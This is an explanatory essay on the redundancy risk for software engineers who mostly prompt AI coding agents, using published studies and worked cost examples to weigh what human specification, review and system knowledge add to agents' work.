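# Redundancy risk for software engineers who mostly prompt AI coding tools, and the measurement of individual contribution

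## Engineers who mostly prompt, and what redundancy means

Software engineers design, build, test and maintain computer programs. Until recently they wrote nearly all of the code by hand. Many now give much of that work to coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which are AI systems that plan, write, run and revise code over many steps. An engineer can describe a change in a sentence or two, wait, and submit whatever comes back. An engineer who spends most of the day this way has some reason to worry about redundancy, which is dismissal because the employer needs fewer people for a kind of work. The employer may wonder what it is paying for.

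How serious the worry is depends on what the job contains besides writing code, which turns out to be a good deal.

### One feature, from request to maintenance

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company sells software by subscription, and its customers keep asking to pause for a month without cancelling. Someone has to turn that request into a specification, a statement of what the software should do that is precise enough to build from. The request doesn't settle whether a paused customer keeps access to old files, whether a customer on an annual plan gets a refund or an extra month at the end, or what happens to a discount that runs out during the pause. A wrong answer costs money however good the code is.

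Teams often record such a task as an "issue" on GitHub, a platform for storing and managing code, where they discuss the requirements and assign an engineer. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, describes the usual next steps. The engineer works on a branch, a separate copy of the code that can change without affecting anyone else, and saves the work in commits, bundles of related changes that the team can later reverse. Pausing a subscription might require changes to the billing schedule, the account page and the emails sent before each renewal. When the work looks finished, the engineer opens a pull request, a set of proposed code changes submitted for review before it joins the shared code.

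The change then goes to code review, where another engineer or a tool checks it and may request changes. Large firms add automated tests, a security scan and a formal approval. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) attribute these steps to the risk of outages and security breaches when many people work on interdependent code. Once the change passes, the team merges it into the main version of the program and eventually packages that version as a numbered release.

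A feature needs maintenance for as long as it exists. Suppose a customer pauses a subscription on 31 January, and the billing program looks for 31 February, finds no such date, and never charges that customer again. No error message appears, so someone has to notice the missing revenue, trace it to the pause button, and fix the fault without charging other customers twice.

### Which stages the tools take over

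The first AI coding tools to spread widely were autocomplete assistants, which suggest code as the engineer types. GitHub Copilot began as one in June 2022. Interactive agents followed in early 2025. They can navigate existing code, edit several files, run tests and correct their own work while the engineer watches and approves the changes. Autonomous agents work unattended. GitHub introduced one in May 2025. An engineer assigns it an issue, as they would to a colleague, and it works on a cloud machine and delivers a draft pull request.

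Interactive and autonomous agents have since become harder to tell apart. Demirer and colleagues point out that Claude Code and Codex can work either way, so the difference lies mostly in how big a task the engineer hands over and how closely they supervise it. In the economists' model of software production, the tools enter at the following points.

| Stage | Autocomplete assistant | Interactive agent | Autonomous agent |
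|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Speeds up the engineer | Writes them; the engineer reviews | Writes them, with or without review |
| Files | No role | Edits them; the engineer reviews | Edits them, with or without review |
| Commits | No role | Speeds up the engineer | Produces them, with or without review |
| Pull requests | No role | Speeds up the engineer | Produces them, with or without review |
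| Whole projects | No role | No role | No role |
| Releases | No role | No role | No role |

This sequence runs from the first line of code to release, so it leaves out the request, the specification and maintenance. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026), a survey of the field, places agents in those stages too. In its scheme, an agent drafts the specification from a statement of intent, and agents propose designs for a person to choose from. Other agents write the tests, and sort and patch faults that come in after release. A person still approves deployment to the live system. The scheme draws partly on industry frameworks, and it describes an emerging pattern but does not measure how many firms work this way. Even so, an engineer who relies on one stage staying human is betting that the tools will not take it over.

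### What the prompting-only engineer leaves out

A prompting-only engineer gives tasks to an agent and passes on the results, adding little specification, checking or system knowledge. The lack of these contributions defines the term, not prompting itself, which nearly everyone on a modern team does.

In the subscription case, this engineer pastes "let customers pause for a month" into the agent. The agent has to handle annual plans somehow, so it picks a rule that nobody at the company has chosen. The tests pass because the agent wrote them to fit its own code. A colleague reviewing the pull request must work out both what the code does and what it should do. When the billing fault turns up in March, the engineer pastes the complaint into the agent or forwards it to somebody who understands billing. The engineer has left specification, checking, system knowledge and responsibility for failures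 to other people or to nobody.

An expert may type just as little, but asks the finance department about annual plans before prompting, warns the agent that the change could break an old discount scheme, tests the date 31 January, and takes responsibility if something still fails. Counting prompts or typed lines would not distinguish these two people. Bhati likens the new role of directing and reviewing to that of a senior engineer or technical lead. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, similarly described engineers who supervise autonomous digital teams (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026). If typing no code were enough to make someone redundant, the best engineers at such firms would be at risk along with the worst.

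A program can run without errors and still return a wrong value, and an engineer who sees it run may sincerely believe that they have checked it. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) gave six AI models 40 statistical programming tasks. In one version, the model only wrote the code, as a chatbot does. In a more agentic version, it could also run the code, revise it and decide when to stop. The added agency raised the success rate from 84% to 97%. It removed almost all of the loud failures, in which the program did not run or did not return every result, but only about half of the silent ones, in which the program ran and returned a wrong value.

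Those were statistical tasks that the researchers could mark right or wrong, and the exact rates will not carry over to a billing system. The pattern probably will, because an agent that runs its own code can detect a crash and fix it, but a plausible wrong number produces no error. An engineer who only confirms that the program runs is therefore repeating a check that the agent has already made. Catching wrong results that don't cause a crash takes someone who knows what the right answer would look like.

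### Who is at risk, and of what

Discussions of engineers at risk from AI often group together people who have little in common. "Junior" describes a career stage, "less skilled" describes how well someone does the job at any rank, "low-effort" describes how hard they try, and "prompting-only" describes how they work. These groups overlap, but someone can belong to one and not the others. A new graduate may test the code with every unusual calendar date. An engineer with twenty years' experience may start only prompting because the manager rewards volume. A less skilled engineer may check the agent's work conscientiously and still miss a fault that a lazy expert may spot in ten minutes.

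The distinction matters for reading the evidence, much of which concerns juniors. Raymond and Dillon found that hiring fell at firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, mainly for junior workers in jobs heavy on coding. Their employment records include seniority and role, and they estimated how much coding each role involved from job descriptions written before Copilot. The data don't show how individual engineers used the tool. The firms also never learned whether the juniors they didn't hire would have become careful engineers or ones who only prompt.

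A firm makes an engineer redundant when it needs less of the work done by people, whatever it thinks of the engineer (the legal tests vary by country). When it dismisses an engineer for poor performance, it usually wants somebody better in the same post. A firm can also shrink without dismissing anyone, by hiring less or by leaving a post empty when its holder resigns. The loss then falls on applicants, most of whom will never know that AI had anything to do with it. An engineer can also keep the job but lose bargaining power, because the employer has little reason to match a rival's offer if almost anyone could do the prompting.

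Hiring can fall without more workers leaving. Raymond and Dillon studied firms that adopted Copilot earlier because a scheduled contract review prompted them to. They estimate that quarterly technical hiring at these firms was 29% lower after a year, while separations (workers leaving by dismissal, layoff or resignation) did not change. An engineer already employed at one of these firms would therefore have been wrong to take falling demand for engineers as a forecast of dismissal. However, the data end in June 2025, and the version of Copilot studied offered autocomplete and a chat window, so the result is weak evidence about what firms do once they have autonomous agents.

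Redundancy and performance also get mixed up in practice. A firm that decides it needs eight engineers instead of ten must choose which two will go. Unless it chooses by something like length of service, it will need to compare what each engineer contributes.

### How much of the code AI writes

The most quoted numbers in this debate are the shares of code written by AI. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed in October and since amended, that its AI, Claude, wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news item on the amended version, adds that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn and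 25% in 2024. Human developers then review that code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

Anthropic and Google build AI models, so they are poor guides to the average employer. Sonar surveyed 1,149 professionals who write code or manage developers, and they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). That definition is looser than Google's, and the figure is older. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. AI-written code is also hard to count. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, points out that agents leave traces in a project's records, such as configuration files or a co-author credit, whereas autocomplete leaves no explicit trace. By October 2026 Pichai was saying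 that the percentage was no longer relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality, as Fraga (2026) reports in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido*.

The main problem, even with a better count, is that the AI's share of the code doesn't measure its share of the value. Suppose the agent writes every line of the pause feature and the engineer supplies one sentence: annual customers get an extra month and no refund. The AI's share of the code is 100% whether that sentence saved the company a great deal of money or saved nothing because the agent would have picked the same rule unprompted.

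The same gap appears across thousands of developers. Demirer and colleagues estimate that developers' lines of code rose by 741% and their releases by 20% when they adopted interactive agents. Judged by lines of code, these developers would seem more than eight times as valuable as before. Releases are also an imperfect measure, since one may matter far more than another, but they are much closer to what customers pay for.

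An engineer who writes the last 10% of the code may be making all the important decisions, or may be typing lines that the agent would have written just as well. The relevant measure for the firm is the engineer's marginal contribution, meaning what the firm would lose if the engineer left and everything else adjusted, with the agent still in place. If nobody notices how much engineers contribute, the firm can keep one who contributes little for years or dismiss one who contributes a lot. The redundancy risk for an engineer who only prompts therefore depends on both whether the contribution is small and whether the firm can tell.

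## What a person adds to a coding agent's work

An engineer's marginal contribution is the difference between the firm as it is and as it would be some time after the engineer left. By then, colleagues would have taken over the work they had time for, other people would be directing the agents, and the firm would have dropped its least important tasks.

*Marginal contribution = value produced with the engineer − value produced without the engineer*

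Both values are net of colleagues' and reviewers' time and the cost of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill for their models. They are not net of the engineer's own pay and overheads, such as equipment and office space, so the firm gains from employing the engineer only if the marginal contribution exceeds these costs.

Suppose an engineer gives an agent 200 tasks a year, each worth $2,000 to the firm once finished. Each task takes half an hour of prompting, at $100 an hour, and an hour and a half of review by another engineer, at $150 an hour. These rates are the value the firm could otherwise get from the same hours. The first engineer appears to produce $400,000 a year, but what the firm would lose without them depends on how busy everyone else is.

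| If the engineer leaves | Finished work lost | Colleagues' prompting time | Review time saved | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues have time to do every task | $0 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Colleagues have no time, but reviewers do | $400,000 | $0 | $45,000 | $355,000 before tokens |
| The review queue is full of equally valuable changes | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If colleagues can take over the engineer's 200 tasks, they finish them all, and the firm loses only the 100 hours they spend prompting. If nobody can take over, the firm loses the work but saves 300 hours of review. When the review queue is full, reviewers spend those hours on other people's changes that were already waiting. If the waiting changes are worth $2,500 each, then however good the engineer's code is, the firm is $100,000 a year better off without the engineer.

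The 200 prompts take about a twentieth of a full-time year. If pay and overheads come to $200,000, the firm loses $190,000 a year on this engineer when colleagues could take over the work, and gains $155,000, before token costs, when they couldn't. An employer might also ask what the engineer does in the other 1,900 hours.

Most teams have enough spare time to take on some of a departing engineer's work, but not all of it. If colleagues can take on half the tasks and every task is worth $2,000, losing the engineer costs $182,500. But if half the tasks are worth $3,500 and half $500, which is the same average, colleagues will take the valuable ones and drop the rest, and the loss is only $32,500. Because a firm gives up its least useful work first, a person's marginal contribution can be far below their average output even when everyone is working hard.

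Token costs cancel out if a colleague would have run the same prompts. Otherwise they count against the engineer, and they can be large. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). That would be $552,000 over 230 working days, more than the $355,000 in the example. An engineer who hands over less than one task a day probably spends far less.

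### How far agents get alone

The example assumes that the agent finishes every task. If it often fails, someone who can complete the failed tasks adds much more than half an hour of typing.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), the source of that spending figure, also covers how often agents succeed unaided. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied a lot by kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Most software engineers' work is closer to writing that code, although it is probably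 harder than most code.

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. If they have learned which tasks an agent can handle, some of the agents' apparent improvement is the researchers' contribution. The estimates also don't show how much human help the other tasks needed, which may have ranged from one sentence to a rewrite.

Maintainers may not want to merge code even if it works. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's change. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in the subject. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. A solution that fails an essential requirement scores zero, and the others get a weighted score for correctness and design. The best model at launch in October, Claude Opus 5.5, scored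 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. No other model Cognition listed reached 30%. These are average scores, so they don't mean maintainers would merge 45.5% of the changes.

The tasks are hard partly because the requests are informal. A request may describe a bug in one part of the program when a neighbouring part has the same bug, and a good solution fixes both. Cognition finds that models are now very good at following long, careful specifications but struggle to infer what the user wants and to respect unstated constraints.

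Many human engineers might score zero on these tasks too. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally accepted, and Cognition's checks often found edge cases that the original change had missed.

Agents already beat experts on some tasks where the goal is explicit and a computer can score the result. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Berkeley researchers deleted the code for the main contribution of each of 48 published computer science papers and asked agents to write something better. With five hours per task and no internet access, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28. An engineer whose main strength is writing difficult code to a clear target should worry more about this than one who is good at working out what the target should be.

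### What people still supply

Working out the target starts with choosing the problem, such as deciding whether letting customers pause a subscription is worth building. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still complain about agents' judgment on questions like this. They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last. In an ordinary software firm, the engineer also competes with product managers and customers, who often know better which problems matter.

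The next step is to specify the solution. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, reviewed 67 sources and concluded that AI-assisted software is unreliable mainly because people specify it carelessly, and less because models lack ability. The sources end in April 2026, and the balance may have shifted since, because stronger models can fill more gaps. Tools also do some of the specifying. GitHub's Spec Kit, for example, starts from a description in ordinary language, checks it for consistency and splits it into tasks. An agent could well notice that the request to pause subscriptions leaves open what happens to annual plans. It can't decide what the company is willing to refund, but the finance department can, and a product manager can ask them without an engineer.

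Some of the steering engineers do while an agent works may be easier to automate than it looks. *PAUSE* (2026) describes a system that stops an agent just before it first edits the source code and gives it a plan to continue with. On a standard set of bug-fixing tasks, this one intervention led the agent to solve 35.4% of the eligible tasks it had previously failed. The agent had already explored the code and run tests by then, so it evidently had much of what it needed. An engineer who mostly tells agents to stop and think again may be doing work that software can do more cheaply.

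Unwritten context is harder to automate. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) cites an observational study of 19 developers working with an agent. Some tried to delegate the whole task and others split it into pieces, but in both groups the main obstacle was that the agent lacked the developers' tacit knowledge. In the subscription case, that knowledge might include the old discount scheme. Once someone writes this down where the agent can find it, the agent can use it without the person who knew it. Engineers who document what they know therefore help their colleagues but make themselves easier to replace. They rarely write down everything, because people often don't realise they know something until the software gets it wrong.

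Catching errors depends on similar knowledge. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were about as prone to defects as human ones, or less so, though developers had used the agents mainly for repetitive, well-structured tasks, which favors them in the comparison. A person's checks are more valuable when they catch silent failures. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, recount a case in which a physicist supervising a coding agent spotted a physically invalid calculation that had passed the numerical tests. Spotting it took knowledge of physics, so a firm that needs someone to catch such errors doesn't necessarily need a software engineer.

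Customers who know their own business can help specify a software tool and notice its mistakes, but connecting it to other systems and keeping it running still takes software engineering. Malo and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents had difficulty integrating business systems with many components. Malo and colleagues also add up what it costs a company to build a tool instead of buying one, including writing, verifying, hosting and maintaining the software, moving data into it, and the expected cost of failures. Better agents clearly reduce the cost of writing the software, but it is still unclear whether they reduce the costs of verification, maintenance and failure.

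Agents have made progress here too. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic describes Claude diagnosing a broken data pipeline, repairing it, testing the repair and then asking an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer's answer is valuable if they understand the repair and what it might break, but an engineer who always says yes adds little beyond taking the blame if something goes wrong.

That name has some value. A firm can ask a person to explain a failure and stay up all night fixing it, and it can make a person, but not an agent, bear some consequences for carelessness. But the person who answers for a tool need not be an engineer, and many companies now seem willing to take responsibility for software they would once have bought. In a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses, which Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents said they had skipped at least one software purchase because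 their organisation could build the functionality with coding agents. The survey didn't establish how well the resulting tools work, and the figure doesn't show that non-engineers built them. Some of these companies may have given their own engineers more to do.

### People with agents against agents alone

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison on code in *CentaurEval*. They tested 45 people, all proficient at coding with and without AI, against five AI models. The models alone passed 0.67% of the tasks, people alone passed 18.89%, and people working with an agent passed 31.11%.

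These results allow a rough calculation of each partner's marginal contribution. Removing the person lowers the pair's result by about 30 percentage points, and removing the agent lowers it by about 12. Together, these drops exceed the pair's total result, which suggests how hard it is to divide credit for joint work.

However, the study was designed so that AI alone would score low. Luo and colleagues wanted tasks that needed both partners, so they kept a type of task only if a common model passed at most 5% of trial versions and each of several leading models passed at most 10%. To make the tasks hard for AI, they used vague requirements, diagrams, poorly documented old code and rules specific to a business. People meet all of these at work, and the study is decent evidence that a competent person can supply what an agent lacks in such cases, but it doesn't show how many of a firm's own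 tasks are like this. The models also date from 2025, so today's agents would presumably pass more of the tasks alone.

Comparisons from real projects are less controlled but cover a more ordinary mix of work. In *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026) studied 7,581 pull requests that GitHub's autonomous agent opened between August and November 2025. Projects merged 62% of the pull requests where nobody sent the agent any further instructions (58% of the total) and 78% of those where somebody did.

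The person's comments probably explain only part of the 16-point gap. Developers probably also comment on changes that are nearly good enough and close the hopeless ones without comment, so the changes that receive comments were better to begin with. The data can't separate the two effects.

In 20 of the pull requests that were examined more closely, people typically suggested a different implementation, refined the requirements, pointed out bugs, or told the agent that it had misunderstood the task. Most of these requests were small. Pull requests where anyone stepped in had a median of two rounds of comments. But in some cases the developer had to lead the agent through the requirements over many rounds, or gave it the same issue several times and got a new pull request each time.

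The 58% overstates how often the agent worked alone, because Sohail and colleagues counted only comments addressed to it and would have missed a developer who fixed the code without commenting. Of the pull requests that projects merged without such comments, 62% also had no added commits from the developer. That leaves about 1,700, or 22% of the total, in which the agent's code was merged with no visible human correction. Somebody may still have read each one carefully before merging it, but an hour of reading that ends in approval leaves the same record as a glance. This illustrates why *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) recommends measuring human effort by active time and review burden as well as by the number of interventions.

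OpenAI's report includes a more subjective comparison. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that the people who work most closely with these agents think the agents are worth more than a large minority of their team, though they may still consider the other 60% indispensable.

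### Whether a prompt can replace the person who writes it

Some argue that firms will replace anyone a prompt can replace. The usual reply is that someone has to write the prompt, check the result and take responsibility for it, and that few people can do this well.

The reply is correct that someone has to write the prompts. When a firm replaces an engineer with a prompt, a colleague, a manager or a customer usually types it instead. But people who can write the prompts are seldom scarce for long. In the example, losing the engineer costs the firm $355,000 if everyone else is too busy to prompt. That seems a strong reason to pay the engineer well, but only until the firm hires someone else or frees a colleague for 100 hours a year. If nearly anyone can write the prompts, the engineer has little bargaining power even while the firm badly needs the work done.

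In the example, however, each hour of prompting creates three hours of review, at a higher hourly rate. An engineer who prompted full-time would submit about 4,000 changes a year and keep three reviewers fully occupied. Bhati expects human review to become the limiting resource once an agent can produce ten plausible changes an hour. The reply is therefore correct that checking is scarce, but this doesn't make an engineer who only prompts more secure, because that engineer adds to the review work without doing any of it.

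Being able to check agents' work doesn't guarantee an engineer a job. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once, according to The Rundown AI, so one capable person can direct a lot of work. Agents may also take over more of the checking. Their unaided success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI nearly tripled in seven months, so an engineer who plans a career around what agents can't do this year is taking a considerable risk.

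For now, though, the engineer in the example can become more valuable by spending more time testing each change and explaining it clearly. Suppose an extra hour of this work per change cuts the colleague's review from an hour and a half to half an hour. The engineer's 200 changes, worth $400,000, then take 100 hours to review instead of 300. If the review queue is full, reviewers could otherwise use those 100 hours to approve about 67 other changes, worth $133,000. The engineer's marginal contribution therefore rises from nothing to about $267,000 before token costs, in return for 200 extra hours of work.

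## Whether AI tools help weaker engineers more than stronger ones

An extra hour of testing makes an engineer more valuable only if the engineer can tell a right result from a wrong one. Weaker engineers, whatever their rank, are worse at this, but they also have more to gain from a tool that can supply knowledge they lack. An AI tool can therefore narrow or widen the gap between weaker and stronger engineers, depending on which effect is larger. This affects who is at risk, because a firm that cuts jobs compares its engineers with each other.

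### Levelling and amplifying

AI tools narrow the gap between weaker and stronger engineers when they supply what the weaker engineer lacks. In the subscription example, a weaker engineer may not know a safe way to add a month to 31 January. If the tool suggests one, that engineer's code improves, while a stronger engineer who already knew it only saves some typing.

The tool amplifies differences between engineers when it multiplies their ability to specify and check work. Engineers can now hand over ten features in the time one used to take. Those who think to ask about annual plans can get ten good features, but those who don't may get ten with rules that nobody chose.

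An AI tool can narrow the gap between weaker and stronger engineers in one part of a task while widening it in another. An autocomplete assistant mostly helps someone who has already decided what to write, so it probably narrows the gap more than it widens it. A coding agent makes up for much more of what an engineer doesn't know, but it leaves specifying the work and checking the result as most of the engineer's job, and weaker engineers tend to be bad at both.

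The best-known evidence that AI tools help weaker workers more comes from customer service. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 support agents at a software firm and found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of novice and low-skilled workers by 34%, with minimal effects for the most experienced, according to Brookings. Support agents handle many similar conversations, so it is fairly easy to see who is good at the job. Researchers who study software engineers usually have to rely on years of experience, job title or past activity instead, none of which measures skill directly.

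### Autocomplete and the first agents

The largest experiments in software tested GitHub Copilot when it was still an autocomplete assistant. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three trials that companies had run to decide whether to adopt it. Microsoft offered Copilot to a random half of 1,746 developers in September 2022. Accenture offered it to about 60% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia in July 2023. A large electronics manufacturer invited 3,054 developers in random order over several weeks. Across the three trials, developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 6% to 46%.

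Only Microsoft's data included each developer's length of service and job level. Copilot raised output there by a statistically significant amount for recent hires and junior staff, but not for longer-serving or senior staff. Cui and colleagues conclude that the tool helped lower-ability workers more, which goes somewhat beyond their data. A recent hire may be an able engineer with fifteen years' experience elsewhere. Senior staff may also spend less of the week coding, which would limit how many pull requests the tool could add, however able they are. When an effect is statistically significant in one group and not in another, the difference between the groups may still be due to chance, especially in data this noisy.

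METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested more experienced engineers in early 2025. Sixteen open-source developers listed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

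This result is consistent with the idea that AI tools help weaker engineers more. The developers knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from the tool, and they spent time correcting code that broke the projects' strict style rules. But METR didn't test any weaker developers, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have done better.

METR's second trial did not find the slowdown again. It began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, though the uncertainty range for each estimate includes no effect.

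The speedup estimates are also probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, in case METR assigned them to be done without it. Becker and colleagues therefore treat their data as only very weak evidence of how large the speedup is.

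*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses the same data to estimate a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 25% for the developer who gained most. These figures don't show whether that developer was a better engineer than the others or had brought more suitable tasks.

Asking engineers how much they gain from AI is easier than running trials but less reliable, so a weaker engineer who feels twice as productive may be wrong. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, compared with a factor of 1.3 a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

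### What experience adds with coding agents

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied what happened after Cursor released its agent in November 2024. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises the results. Once the agent became the default, 24 organisations that already used Cursor merged 39% more code each week, relative to eight organisations that didn't have it. They didn't undo significantly more of their changes in the next six months. The study compared whole organisations, so it can't show which engineers gained.

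Sarkar measured how often individual developers accepted the code that the tool offered. Less experienced developers accepted more code from autocomplete, but more experienced developers accepted more from the agent. An extra 6.6 years of experience was associated with a 6% higher acceptance rate for the agent's code, even after Sarkar controlled for role, sector and seniority. Experienced developers were also slightly more likely to plan a change before giving it to the agent, and people who planned first accepted more of its code. According to LeadDev, Sarkar suggests that agents may shift the work from typing code towards instructing and evaluating.

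This is only weak evidence of amplifying, because an engineer who accepts everything has a perfect acceptance rate regardless of skill. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, and they seem unlikely to have been better at specifying software. They may have asked for simpler things or checked the code less closely.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether the work succeeded. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale, from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than the reverse. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar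 programming language would count as a beginner, while an accountant who can't program but knows exactly which rules a script has to enforce would count as an expert.

Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user appeared to have achieved their goal and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or saved work.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
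| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Failed with no code written, among sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These rates compare sessions that were alike in kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and whether the user worked in software. Experts also got more out of each prompt, which typically led the agent to take 12 actions, compared with five for a novice.

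Most of the difference lies between novices and intermediate users, so an engineer who gains a working knowledge of a task gets most of the benefit, and mastery adds only a little. This is more encouraging for weaker engineers who are willing to learn than for experts who hope to be paid for being much better than competent colleagues.

The model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a session that went badly for other reasons could make the user look like a novice. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, also couldn't see whether anyone used the resulting code.

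A bigger problem is that the data contain no sessions without Claude, so they can't show who gains more from it. Suppose novices would have succeeded at none of these tasks alone and experts at 25%. The tool would then have added 15 percentage points for the novices and 8 for the experts, though the experts would still succeed more than twice as often. So although stronger users do better with agents in these data, weaker users may have gained more from them.

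### Why less active does not mean less skilled

Demirer and colleagues compare developers before and after they adopted each kind of tool, dividing them into four equal groups by how many commits they had been making each week. The table gives the increase in commits 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column is a rough calculation from each group's average before it adopted interactive agents.

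| Earlier activity | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Extra commits a week with interactive agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +85% | +217% | +105% | 0.9 |
| Second quarter | +26% | +113% | +35% | 1.7 |
| Third quarter | +21% | +79% | +17% | 3.3 |
| Most active quarter | +21% | +62% | +7% | 13 |

The least active developers had the largest percentage gains from every generation of tool. This does not necessarily mean that the tools narrow the gap between developers, or that agents help weaker engineers most.

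But the study grouped developers by their activity in public projects, and the least active quarter had averaged only 0.4 commits (saved changes) a week before they adopted interactive agents. Hardly anyone who writes software full-time commits that rarely. Many probably did their main work in private projects, which the study's data didn't include, or wrote code as a hobby. Others may have been senior engineers who spent their time on design and review. This grouping puts an excellent engineer who contributes to a public project twice a month below a mediocre one who commits every small change.

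Percentage gains also exaggerate the improvement of developers who started with very little output. The most active developers gained about 13 commits a week from interactive agents, and the least active gained less than one. The ratio between the groups shrank, but the absolute gap grew. The absolute gap matters more to a firm that wants finished work, although commits are also a poor measure of finished work.

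One comparison in the study suggests that stronger engineers may benefit more. Developers who adopted Claude Code increased their own commits by 199%, against 43% for those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent. Demirer and colleagues suggest that Claude Code's users may have been more sophisticated coders who would benefit more from any tool, but the data can't distinguish that explanation from Claude Code being a better tool.

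### What one expert can do

Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) shows how much a capable engineer can get out of an agent. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript. It consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in the language Zig. Sumner ported it to another language, Rust, in 11 days, or almost 50,000 lines a day, with one engineer supervising Claude. Nobody can type that fast, so the engineer must have spent almost all of the effort directing Claude and checking its work, and would count as someone who mostly prompts if judged by typed code.

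The case is good evidence of what is possible, but much weaker evidence that agents widen the gap between strong and weak engineers, because nobody gave a weaker engineer the same agent and the same 11 days. That engineer might have produced a broken program, or a slightly worse one in three weeks.

A port is also an unusually good task for an agent, because the old program fully specifies what the new one should do and a computer can run both and compare the results. Most requests at an ordinary company are more like the one to pause subscriptions, where nobody has decided what the right behaviour is. Sumner was also working for the company that makes the agent, since Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025. And people seldom publish accounts of ports they abandoned, so the published accounts overrepresent successes.

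Even strong engineers can't increase their output indefinitely by running more agents. Simon Willison, a programmer with 25 years' experience who helped create the web framework Django, can run four agents on four problems at once but is worn out by about 11 in the morning, according to *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (Desikan, 2026). If checking the agents' work is what tires people, then the expert's attention limits how much agents can help, and faster agents won't raise that limit much unless they also need less checking.

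### Whether relying on the tool keeps weak engineers weak

The discussion so far has treated skill as fixed, but a weak engineer could become competent within a year, and how they use the tool may affect whether they do.

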